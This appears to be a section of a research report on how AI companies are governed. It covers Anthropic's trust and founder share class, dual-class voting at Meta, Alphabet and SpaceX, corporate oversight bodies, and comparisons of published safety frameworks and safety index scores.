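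The comparison with ice cream is also a poor guide to how large a loss is too large. Unilever lost billions over a decision about one licensee that had nothing to do with product safety. If Anthropic's trustees held back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, investors might lose just as much, but the public would gain far more. Fried and Reiter's argument is more persuasive when guardians misjudge the effects of their decisions than when they judge correctly and the decision is merely expensive.

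The public offering has probably made the kill switch less useful to investors too. If removing the trustees now requires the founders' agreement, outside shareholders can't stop trustees who overreach unless the founders also object. The founders usually would object if the trustees had attacked the company's leadership, but they might not if they agreed with the trustees on a costly safety measure, which is when investors would most want an override.

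### The charge that the trust is powerless

Critics on LessWrong and related forums argued for years that the trust's strength depends on how hard it is for stockholders to override it, and Anthropic had not disclosed the threshold for doing so. If Amazon and Google held a large part of the voting stock, a few profit-minded investors might reach it easily. Fried and Reiter praised the same override. It discourages trustees from acting, which lowers the risk that they do too much but raises the risk that they do too little.

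Later information answers part of the complaint. If Longterm Wiki's figures are right, the threshold for overriding the trust was high. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes. Large investors therefore seem less of a threat to the trust than its critics feared, and an override by the founders and employees now seems more of one.

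Critics also had a point about the trustees' delays in appointing directors. The trustees had the right to appoint a majority of the board for some time before they used it, and they then left a seat empty for months. There may be an innocent explanation, such as difficulty finding qualified people without a conflict of interest. But the delays make it unlikely that the trustees were pressing for control.

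Even a trust with secure powers may not use them for safety. Mowshowitz argues that the LTBT looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and its known appointees come from business and government. Anthropic's prospectus implies that this breadth is deliberate. It describes five-class control as serving a balance between investors, the public and the mission, and says Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. That aim is coherent, but a trust that seeks balance will sometimes approve a launch that one devoted to safety would have stopped.

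After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, clients and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and TIME reports that he told all of them it could not. His answer supports Fried and Reiter's view that Anthropic carries less risk for investors. It also gives the critics some support, because if the trust could never cause a sudden change of leadership that investors dislike, it could not do so even with good reason.

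Anthropic has also said that the trust can be enforced in court by the company and by stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Both might prefer a weak trust. By contrast, state attorneys general could object on the public's behalf at OpenAI. If Anthropic's founders, employees and investors all agreed to weaken the trust, it is not obvious who would have both the legal right and a reason to stop them.

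The trust still has some power over the company. Its trustees can elect and remove four directors without anyone else's approval, and those four can change the company's strategy or dismiss its chief executive. The founders could reverse such a decision only by persuading many other people, which would be slow and very public. The trust would be more effective in a dispute that divided the founders or the staff than against a united company.

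### One motive or two

The founders' ideals explain the trust fairly well. The founders said they distrusted investor control, and they gave outsiders a growing right to choose directors who could dismiss the founders. They did this when the company was worth far less than it is now, and they kept the arrangement when it went public. Founders who mainly wanted power would have had little reason to create the trust, because supervoting shares would have protected them from investors without exposing them to trustees.

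The Class F share is more consistent with bargaining strength. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion when it began the listing process. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed over the next year under its purchase and lease commitments. It could have postponed the offering if investors had rejected its terms. But demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell more shares than planned at a price above the advertised range, and the stock opened 34% above that price.

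However, the timing doesn't show whether the founders' opportunity to gain control or their need for it mattered more. Founders usually obtain extra votes just before a listing, when it is easiest. A listing also increases their need for protection, since anyone can then buy shares and campaign against management.

Anthropic may have adopted both the trust and the founder votes to keep investors from running the company. In the prospectus, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the founders believe that, they would see protecting themselves from shareholders as protecting the mission. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which makes it less likely that personal wealth was their main aim but doesn't rule out an attachment to power.

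But the trust was such good evidence of the founders' ideals because it suggested that they distrusted themselves, and this explanation leaves that out. If they had wanted outsiders to check them as well, they could have given the 50.1% to the trust. Instead they took it themselves, and they can probably now veto any attempt to abolish the trust, and overrule it if their employees help. They may sincerely think that a group of part-time trustees would use general voting power badly, but an observer can't distinguish that belief from ordinary self-confidence.

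The founders' decision to share the votes equally is also ambiguous. It leaves control much less concentrated than at Meta, where Zuckerberg has control, and it fits a concern about giving one person too much power. But the seven founders' shareholdings differ by less than 2%, so Amodei may have been unable to get sole control even if he wanted it. The equal votes could reflect bargaining as easily as a shared principle.

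Statements made since the listing can't show whether safety commitments shaped Anthropic's governance, because the structure was already in place. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A promise is easier to revise than a share class, as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy shows. The Class F share makes his promise more credible in one respect, because shareholders can't vote him out for a costly delay, but it doesn't protect him from suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is close to seven times its cash at the end of September. A long pause in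 releasing models could make those bills hard to pay.

Most plausibly, bargaining strength let the founders depart from ordinary terms in both 2023 and 2026, and their ideals explain why one of those departures was a trust that could remove them. The founders' votes can be explained without a safety motive, since founders who have none ask for the same thing. Anthropic is therefore good evidence that ideals can shape governance when founders are in a strong position, but weaker evidence that founders will keep accepting new limits on themselves as their position improves. The case for ideals would be considerably stronger if the trustees elected a director over the founders' objections and the founders then left that director in place.

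## Founder voting power at other labs

Anthropic's co-founders took 50.1% of the general votes while investors were competing to fund their company. If bargaining strength explains their majority, equally sought-after founders elsewhere should also have kept control, whatever they had said about safety. Mark Zuckerberg kept control of Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept control of Alphabet, and Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

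### How a small stake becomes a majority

A company with dual-class shares has supervoting shares, usually held by founders, alongside ordinary ones. Suppose each founder share carries k votes and every other share carries one. If the founders own a fraction f of all the shares, they have kf votes for every 1 − f votes that other people have. They hold a majority when

kf > 1 − f, or equivalently f > 1/(k + 1).

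Founders need more than half of a company's shares to hold a majority of votes if every share carries one vote. If their shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, they need more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes per share, they need about 4.8%.

A founder who starts with 20% of the shares and ten votes for each can therefore let the company more than double its share count before losing the majority. That is valuable to a lab that keeps raising money. Issuing enough new shares would still end the founder's majority, whereas the votes of Anthropic's founder share adjust to stay at 50.1%.

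Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If 40% of a company's shares carry no votes, founders with ten votes per share need only about 5.5% of the company (0.6/11) to hold half the votes. The threshold rises if other people also own ten-vote shares.

### Meta and Alphabet

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion one-vote Class A shares and 342 million ten-vote Class B shares as of late April. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter citing the company's proxy statement. He therefore controls about 61% of the votes with 13.5% of the shares. Meta could issue another 1.2 billion Class A shares, equal to nearly half its existing shares, before he lost his majority.

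At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to give every share an equal vote got 26.5% of the votes. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least two-thirds of the outside votes were in favour, and his control changed the result. The proposal's supporters say that outside support was 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, an entry in an investor network's database.

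Another proposal asked Meta to report every year on the risks of using data unethically in its AI. It got 10.2% of the vote, which implies support from roughly a quarter to a third of outside votes. Zuckerberg's control probably decided the vote on share structure, but the AI proposal would probably have failed even without his votes. The AI proposal mostly concerned data and privacy, so it is weak evidence of how investors would vote on a dangerous model.

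Meta's stated aims don't explain its voting rules. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the company's mission as building the future of human connection and describes a vision of "personal superintelligence". One of Meta's principles is to keep people safe, but this is a general promise about its services. The company also went public with dual-class shares in 2012, long before it competed to build the most capable AI models.

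Google adopted its dual-class structure when it went public in 2004 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), ten years before it bought DeepMind. DeepMind's safety mission therefore can't be the reason for Alphabet's voting rules either. Page and Brin together control about 52% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc.* Their majority is much smaller than Zuckerberg's, and if they disagreed about DeepMind, outside shareholders could decide the matter.

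Google's founders set their terms before selling shares to the public, whereas DeepMind's leaders sought independence only after selling their whole company. This contrast fits the argument from bargaining strength well, and DeepMind's founders, who had the stronger safety aims, ended up with less control.

### SpaceX and Tesla

Musk has more control over SpaceX than Zuckerberg has over Meta. Before the listing in June 2026, he held 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares and 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). These percentages imply he owned about half the shares. Fortune (2026) reported lower figures, 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, from a letter by fund overseers who objected to the structure. The listing will have reduced his share of the votes somewhat, because it added one-vote shares.

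Musk can control SpaceX's board without a majority of all the votes. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B holders have the right to elect most of the directors. Musk can therefore choose a majority of the board as long as he has most of the Class B votes, however many Class A shares the company issues. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so, as the fund overseers pointed out, he can't be removed unless he votes for it himself.

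SpaceX's mission, according to its prospectus as quoted by Fortune (2026), is to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and spread consciousness to the stars. The mission contains no safety aim, and xAI had given up its benefit corporation status before it joined SpaceX.

Musk kept control of SpaceX even though its AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. A simple version of the argument from capital dependence would predict that such heavy losses push a lab towards ordinary investor terms. The merger may have helped him. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue in 2025, so investors had reasons to buy the shares that had little to do with AI.

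Musk had less voting power at his car company, Tesla, which had been public for years and gave every share one vote. In early 2024 he owned about 13% of it. According to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

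Two years later, Musk listed SpaceX, which develops AI, on terms that stop anyone from overturning him. This is only one founder, and SpaceX is also a rocket company. But his bargaining position predicts how much control he had at each company much better than the principle he stated, and he may have asked for only 25% of Tesla because he couldn't get more.

### Mira Murati's board vote

Press reports say that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, holds a decisive vote on the board of her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. The company is private, and no public filing confirms the terms.

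Delaware law lets a company's charter give one director more votes than the others. For example, if four directors had one vote each, a fifth director with five votes would win every decision. She would have more direct control than a founder with supervoting shares, who has to replace any directors who disagree. But anyone who could remove her from the board could end that control.

If the reports are right, Murati got unusually good terms. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in a typical start-up take board seats and often hold most of the votes. They cite NetScaler, where the venture capital firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the company and a founder with 3%.

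When Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, it promised to prevent misuse of its models and share safety practices with other developers. A founder could keep those promises with or without a decisive vote, so they don't explain why Murati would want one. Investors may have agreed to give her one partly because of her reputation.

### Evidence from thousands of public offerings

Much better data exist for ordinary companies. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues, 2021) covers 5,907 initial public offerings on US exchanges between 1994 and 2019, 607 of them dual-class. It identifies who controlled each dual-class company and measures the "wedge", the percentage of votes a person or group has minus their percentage of the economic rights. Founders who were in control had an average wedge of 26 percentage points, compared with about 47 for Zuckerberg.

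Founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of all offerings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. The share of dual-class companies controlled by others, such as parent companies, stayed fairly stable. A general change in investors' attitude to dual-class shares would probably have affected that share too.

Aggarwal and colleagues explain the increase by founders' alternatives to going public. Suppose a founder can sell 20% of her company to private investors or to the public at the same price, but a public offering might fail. With one vote per share, she would have 80% of the votes either way, so she has no reason to risk a public offering. If public investors accept ten votes for each of her shares, she would have about 98% of the votes, and might go public if she values control. When private investors have more money, she can more easily refuse an offering that doesn't include extra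 votes.

This model assumes that every additional vote is valuable, although a founder with 80% of the votes already wins every ordinary vote. The argument is more realistic for founders whose share of the votes would otherwise fall below half.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the supply of private money in each industry in the year before an offering. They compared each industry with itself over time and adjusted for years when dual-class shares were more common across all industries. The table shows the results for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, a typical amount of variation.

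| Measure of private capital | Size of increase | Probability that a founder controls a dual-class company | Average founder wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that venture funds had raised but not yet invested | $30.4 billion | +3.0 percentage points | +0.85 points |
| Later-stage venture investment | $5.5 billion | +3.1 percentage points | +1.08 points |

Only 4.8% of the companies had dual-class shares and a founder in control, so a three-percentage-point increase is large in relative terms. Even then, more than nine in ten companies would go public without that arrangement.

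Aggarwal and colleagues found no such relationship for parent companies and private equity firms, which seldom need to bargain with venture investors. Accounting for strong stock markets and waves of takeovers barely changed the results. In a separate sample of 56 large start-ups with dual-class shares, 43 had adopted the structure before going public, on average about nine months before. This supports the idea that founders do most of their bargaining over votes shortly before a listing.

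The study also examined how founder control relates to companies' need for capital. After cloud computing arrived in 2006, software firms could rent computers instead of buying them, and founders in the industries that benefited became more likely to keep control than founders elsewhere. Among companies with venture funding, the probability of founder control was about half a percentage point lower for each additional funding round. The second finding is harder to interpret because struggling companies may need more rounds.

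All of this evidence is observational. Investors may put more money into an industry because its founders are unusually impressive, and those founders might have got extra votes anyway. The data also end in 2019, before most of today's AI labs existed.

The theory makes conflicting predictions about founder control at AI labs, because the labs need far more capital than software firms did but also have more investors competing to supply it. The founders of Anthropic and SpaceX kept control despite enormous costs, which suggests that competition among investors mattered more. Cases where founders failed to raise enough money might suggest the opposite, but those founders rarely end up running a leading lab.

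### What founders do with control

Founder control protects the founder's preferences, whatever they are, and is common in technology companies with no safety mission, such as the messaging company Snap. It therefore can't by itself show that a founder cares about safety. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research that found dual-class shares more often in media companies and in companies named after a person, where running the business may bring personal satisfaction.

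Founder-controlled companies behave quite differently from one another. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, contrasts Alphabet, which has published annual updates on its AI principles since 2019, with Meta, which says very little beyond what the law requires. It describes xAI's commitments as "spare". If founder voting control determined how much a company disclosed about AI safety, Alphabet and Meta should disclose more similar amounts.

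The best defence of founder control is that it lets a founder be cautious when caution is unprofitable. Suppose Zuckerberg wanted to delay a model for safety testing, at a cost of $10 billion to Meta's shareholders. He would bear about $1.35 billion of that, and the other shareholders would bear the rest but could not stop him. Meta's board argues that the share structure lets management focus on the long term. The company has kept funding Reality Labs, its virtual reality and wearables division, through years of losses, and the division accounted for about $21 billion of Meta's costs in 2025. A founder who cared as much about safety could fund it with the same persistence.

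But the same votes would protect a reckless founder. If Zuckerberg released a model too early and the resulting disaster cost shareholders $10 billion, he would again bear only about $1.35 billion. Other shareholders could sell their shares or perhaps sue, but they could not vote him out. A founder who is careful today would also keep this protection if ten years of competition changed his mind.

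Research on company value doesn't settle whether investors are right to accept this risk. Some of the studies that Aggarwal and colleagues review link larger wedges to lower value, while others find no effect or a positive one. Recent work suggests that dual-class companies are worth more around the time they go public and less once they mature. These studies measure returns to shareholders, so they could miss a danger that falls mainly on the public.

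Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs Offer Solution to Unicorn Governance Failure*, argues that dual-class listings can help fix poor governance at large private start-ups. A listing does force a founder to disclose more, which makes the founder's mistakes easier to see, but disclosure doesn't give anyone the votes to correct them. Outsiders got audited figures on SpaceX's AI losses from its prospectus, whereas they still can't verify Murati's voting rights.

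A "sunset" clause ends a founder's extra votes after a fixed period or once the founder's stake falls below a certain level. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends phasing out dual-class shares over seven years. Aggarwal and colleagues found that sunset clauses were becoming more common but were rarer in companies under founder control, as one would expect if strong founders can refuse them.

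A sunset clause would make a lab safer only if the people who gained power were more careful than the founder. At Meta, those people would be the outside shareholders, and most of them seem to have opposed even a report on how the company uses data in its AI.

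## Which labs have oversight bodies and detailed safety frameworks

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but a panel of outsiders can overrule him on whether a post stays on Facebook. Voting control doesn't determine how much a founder lets others check particular decisions. Oversight bodies can review those decisions, and safety frameworks can set rules for them in advance. Researchers have scored many companies' frameworks, which allows a rough numerical comparison.

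### Five features of an oversight body

An "ethics board" might be a few employees who meet when the chief executive asks them to, or a separate legal entity with binding powers. Five features show how much power such a body has:

- who appoints its members
- what information it sees
- whether it can block a decision
- how it votes
- who can abolish it.

An oversight body's independence depends largely on who appoints its members and who can abolish it. Managers can dismiss an internal team that annoys them, and Twitter effectively closed its Ethical AI team in 2022 by firing several members. Outsiders are harder to silence but usually know less. They mostly rely on what the company sends them, which may arrive late or inside a very long document, whereas employees can ask a colleague what went wrong with a test.

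The strength of a veto depends on its legal basis. If a company breaks a contract to follow an outside board's decisions, a court may only order it to pay compensation. Rights attached to a share are generally easier to enforce, and Anthropic's trust gets its power to elect directors from such a share. A body with no legal power can still embarrass the company. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned, which effectively ended it.

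Voting rules can make a release easier or harder to stop. Suppose a committee has nine members. If it needs seven votes to stop a release, three members who support the release or are unsure can keep it on schedule. If it needs seven votes to approve a release, three members with doubts can stop it. It also matters whether members can call an urgent meeting themselves or have to wait for management to invite them.

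### Oversight at Google, Meta and DeepMind

| | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board | Google DeepMind's safety councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Google | A formation committee chose the first members; the board has a large say in choosing later ones | Google DeepMind's management |
| What it sees | Whatever Google chose to share | Appeals, public information and what Meta shares | Internal information |
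| Whether it can block a decision | No | Yes, on individual pieces of content | Unclear |
| How it votes | It closed before this mattered | A panel drafts a decision and a majority of members must approve it | Not public |
| Who can abolish it | Google | Meta could eventually stop funding it | Google DeepMind's management |

Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 to get outside advice on AI ethics. Employees petitioned against one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank, and another member resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Staff therefore had much more influence over Google in this episode than the council did, as OpenAI's staff had more influence than its board in 2023.

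Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Facebook, as Meta was then called, finalised the board's charter in September 2019, and Zuckerberg said its decisions on content would be binding even if he disagreed, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). Meta pays for the board through a trust it funds several years ahead, so it can't quickly cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling, but it also appoints the trustees. Board members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

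The board still uses its power. In September 2026 it required Meta to remove two AI-made videos, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), a Hungarian news report. One showed a Scottish politician making a fabricated remark about refugees. Meta had left that video up, but agreed to remove it after the ruling. The board also called Meta's rules on AI-made content fundamentally inadequate, but it can't rewrite them. Meta only has to respond to its recommendations within 60 days.

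The board can't make binding decisions about whether Meta trains or releases an AI model. Zuckerberg gave up the final say over individual posts, which are often controversial and rarely worth much money, but kept it over decisions worth billions. He may have benefited, because outsiders now take some of the blame for unpopular rulings. Meta has no safety mission comparable to Anthropic's, so its board shows that a company can accept binding oversight for other reasons, at least when little money is at stake.

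Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether projects should go ahead, and its AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from more powerful future systems. Both are internal, so they probably learn more about the lab's models than an outside board would. But their powers have become less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the second version of DeepMind's safety framework named both councils and a Google compliance council. The third version replaced those names with "appropriate governance function".

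The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement, though the councils may be doing the same work as before. DeepMind's leaders had once asked Google for legal independence, which would have been much stronger protection than internal councils with uncertain powers. This outcome is consistent with the leaders' weak bargaining position after the sale, although Google could have given the councils a clear veto without making DeepMind independent.

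### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from six researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. First published in December 2025, it covers twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four headings, each with equal weight:

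- identifying risks, including ones nobody has listed yet
- analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable
- treating risks, for example with better security or limits on misuse
- governance, meaning who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks that the company followed its rules.

Each company received between 0% and 100% on every criterion. A score of 25% meant partial coverage with few details, and 75% meant substantial detail with minor gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three areas. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

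Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and borrows from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. In governance, it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies are therefore leaving out governance measures that at least one competitor has already promised.

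Only three companies scored above 10% for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI got 90%, because its Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions and its board can reverse them. The South Korean internet company Naver also got 90%, because its board or risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic got 25%. Its board approved changes to the safety policy and received reports, but the policy didn't mention a dedicated risk committee. The researchers assessed a May 2025 version of the policy, but Anthropic's 2026 prospectus lists a safety and risk committee.

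Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was the only clear example of an oversight body outside a company's board. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion because its policy provided the trust with reports on models and required the company to consult the trust about policy changes. Meta scored zero because its oversight body rules on Facebook posts and doesn't oversee the risks covered by the company's safety framework.

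Even the highest-scoring frameworks left most decisions to executives. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed test results and recommended what to do, but OpenAI's leaders could act without the group's participation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies described no role for internal auditors.

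Board oversight may soon become more common. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Reviewing compliance would not in itself give a committee the power to stop a release, and at Meta and SpaceX the founder can replace the directors who sit on it.

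### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than SaferAI's assessment because it covers how responsibly companies behave as well as what they promise in their frameworks. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in each area.

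The experts graded companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table shows the overall results and the two areas closest to governance, as given in the institute's summary.

| Company | Overall grade | Average | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
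|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic ranks first for governance among the leading labs in both the index and SaferAI's assessment, followed by OpenAI. The two assessments differ on the other labs. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 16% for governance and Google DeepMind's 12%, while xAI got an F in the index and DeepMind a C−. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence each assessment used. In its framework, xAI promises to protect whistleblowers and says it may survey employees about AI's future, and SaferAI gave it points for both. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful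 safety team.

The index is harder to check than SaferAI's scores, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven experts gave a C or that they disagreed sharply. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can look up the passage behind it.

### Do size or a safety mission predict the scores?

Bigger companies should have higher governance scores if administrative capability explains governance, while companies that had a safety mission before they wrote a framework should score higher if stated commitments explain it. The comparison below is this report's calculation, not part of SaferAI's assessment.

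No published list ranks all twelve companies by size, so the calculation groups them into three tiers by their rough value in late 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, were each worth more than $1 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each worth more than $100 billion. Naver, Cohere, the coding start-up Magic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 are in the smallest tier, though G42's value isn't public. Companies in the same tier share an average rank, so the five largest, which would occupy ranks 1 to 5, each get a 3.

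| Company | Overall score | Governance score | Governance rank | Size rank | Clear safety mission before its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 2 | 10.5 | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 4 | 3 | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 5 | 3 | No |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 6 | 3 | No |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7 | 10.5 | No |
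| xAI | 16% | 16% | 8 | 7 | Unclear |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 9 | 3 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 11 | 10.5 | Unclear |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12 | 10.5 | No |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With tied ranks, one calculates it as the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. If a is a company's governance rank, b is its size rank and 6.5 is the average rank, the result is:

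ρ = Σ(a − 6.5)(b − 6.5) / √[Σ(a − 6.5)² × Σ(b − 6.5)²] = 15 / √(143 × 126) ≈ 0.11.

Size therefore barely predicts the governance scores of these twelve companies. With so few companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.59 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The correlation between size and overall scores is 0.32, which is also well below that threshold.

One unusual company can change a correlation in such a small group, so the next table shows the correlation without each of the five leading labs in turn, and then without G42.

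| Company left out | Correlation between size and governance score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Anthropic | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.20 |
| Meta | 0.20 |
| xAI | 0.11 |
| G42 | 0.30 |

Leaving out any one lab does not produce a strong relationship. Leaving out G42 changes the result most, and is a reasonable check because SaferAI helped write G42's framework before scoring it, as the researchers disclose. Even without favouritism, a company will probably score well if its advisers share its graders' idea of good risk management. G42 also has wealthy backers, so placing it in the smallest tier may understate its resources. Moving it up one tier gives a correlation of 0.22.

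However, these twelve companies all kept their promise to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six others that had made the promise but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). All six belong in the smallest tier. Adding them with a governance score of zero raises the correlation to about 0.58, which would rarely occur by chance among eighteen companies.

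Of those eighteen companies, all eight in the two largest tiers published a framework, compared with four of the ten in the smallest. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft shortly before it made the promise. Administrative capability seems to affect whether a company publishes a framework, but not so much how strict it is. Location is another possible explanation, because five of the six companies that published nothing are based outside the United States.

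The evidence on safety missions depends on which companies count as having one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly had one, and their governance scores average 32%, compared with 19% for the other nine. Three companies picked at random from the twelve would rank at least as high about 19% of the time, so this only weakly supports the idea that stated commitments predict governance. xAI's mission is ambiguous, and Magic has described its work as a path to safe AGI. Counting both as having a safety mission narrows the gap to 24% versus 21%.

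The AI Safety Index gives stated commitments more support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three of nine places, which would happen by chance one time in 84. But the experts knew which company they were grading, so a lab's reputation for caring about safety may have influenced them. Some of the index also measures stated concern fairly directly, such as when it criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. The three labs also lead on governance and accountability, where this overlap is less of a problem.

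The index concludes that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how their companies do business and what laws they support, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is compatible with its rankings, because a safety mission might help predict which lab is more careful than its competitors even if every lab is less careful than it claims.

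### Good drafting or real restraint

A framework can get a high score because a company is willing to limit itself or because it employs people who write thorough policies. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process works. For example, a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. Amazon scored highest for keeping its models secure, at 74%, after describing its security for nearly three pages and naming encryption standards. Amazon may well have excellent security, but a company with equally good security and a one-page summary would have scored lower.

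A company can also easily make ambitious promises about situations it doesn't expect to face, such as promising to stop at a dangerous level of ability when its models are nowhere near it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading labs got the best score. SaferAI's researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies with less capable models may feel less pressure to carry out what they write.

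xAI shows how far a document and a lab's conduct can diverge. It released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A draft of the framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, which xAI published the following month, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the episode is consistent with decoupling, the gap between formal rules and practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

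SaferAI's researchers accept that they may underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate companies that promise more than they do. But they say they chose practices a company ought to document in public. A low score therefore means that the framework, read at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. The researchers also stopped giving credit for research papers and model cards, partly because large companies publish more of them. As a result, the scores depend less on staff numbers than their earlier ratings did, though writing a detailed framework still takes work.

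The scores are evidence against the simplest version of the drafting objection. Alphabet and Meta can afford as many policy writers and lawyers as they want, but Google DeepMind got 12% for governance and Meta got 15%, both below the median. Skilled lawyers might even lower a score by removing promises that could create legal trouble. DeepMind's framework used to commit the lab to updating its safety arguments as it learned more, but in the newer version these "may be updated if deemed necessary".

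An independent audit could help show whether a lab restrains itself or only has a well-written framework, but the audits companies have promised are limited. G42 committed to an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, which would check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A lab with weak procedures could pass such a review by following them. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

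## How rivals, law and incidents change safety rules

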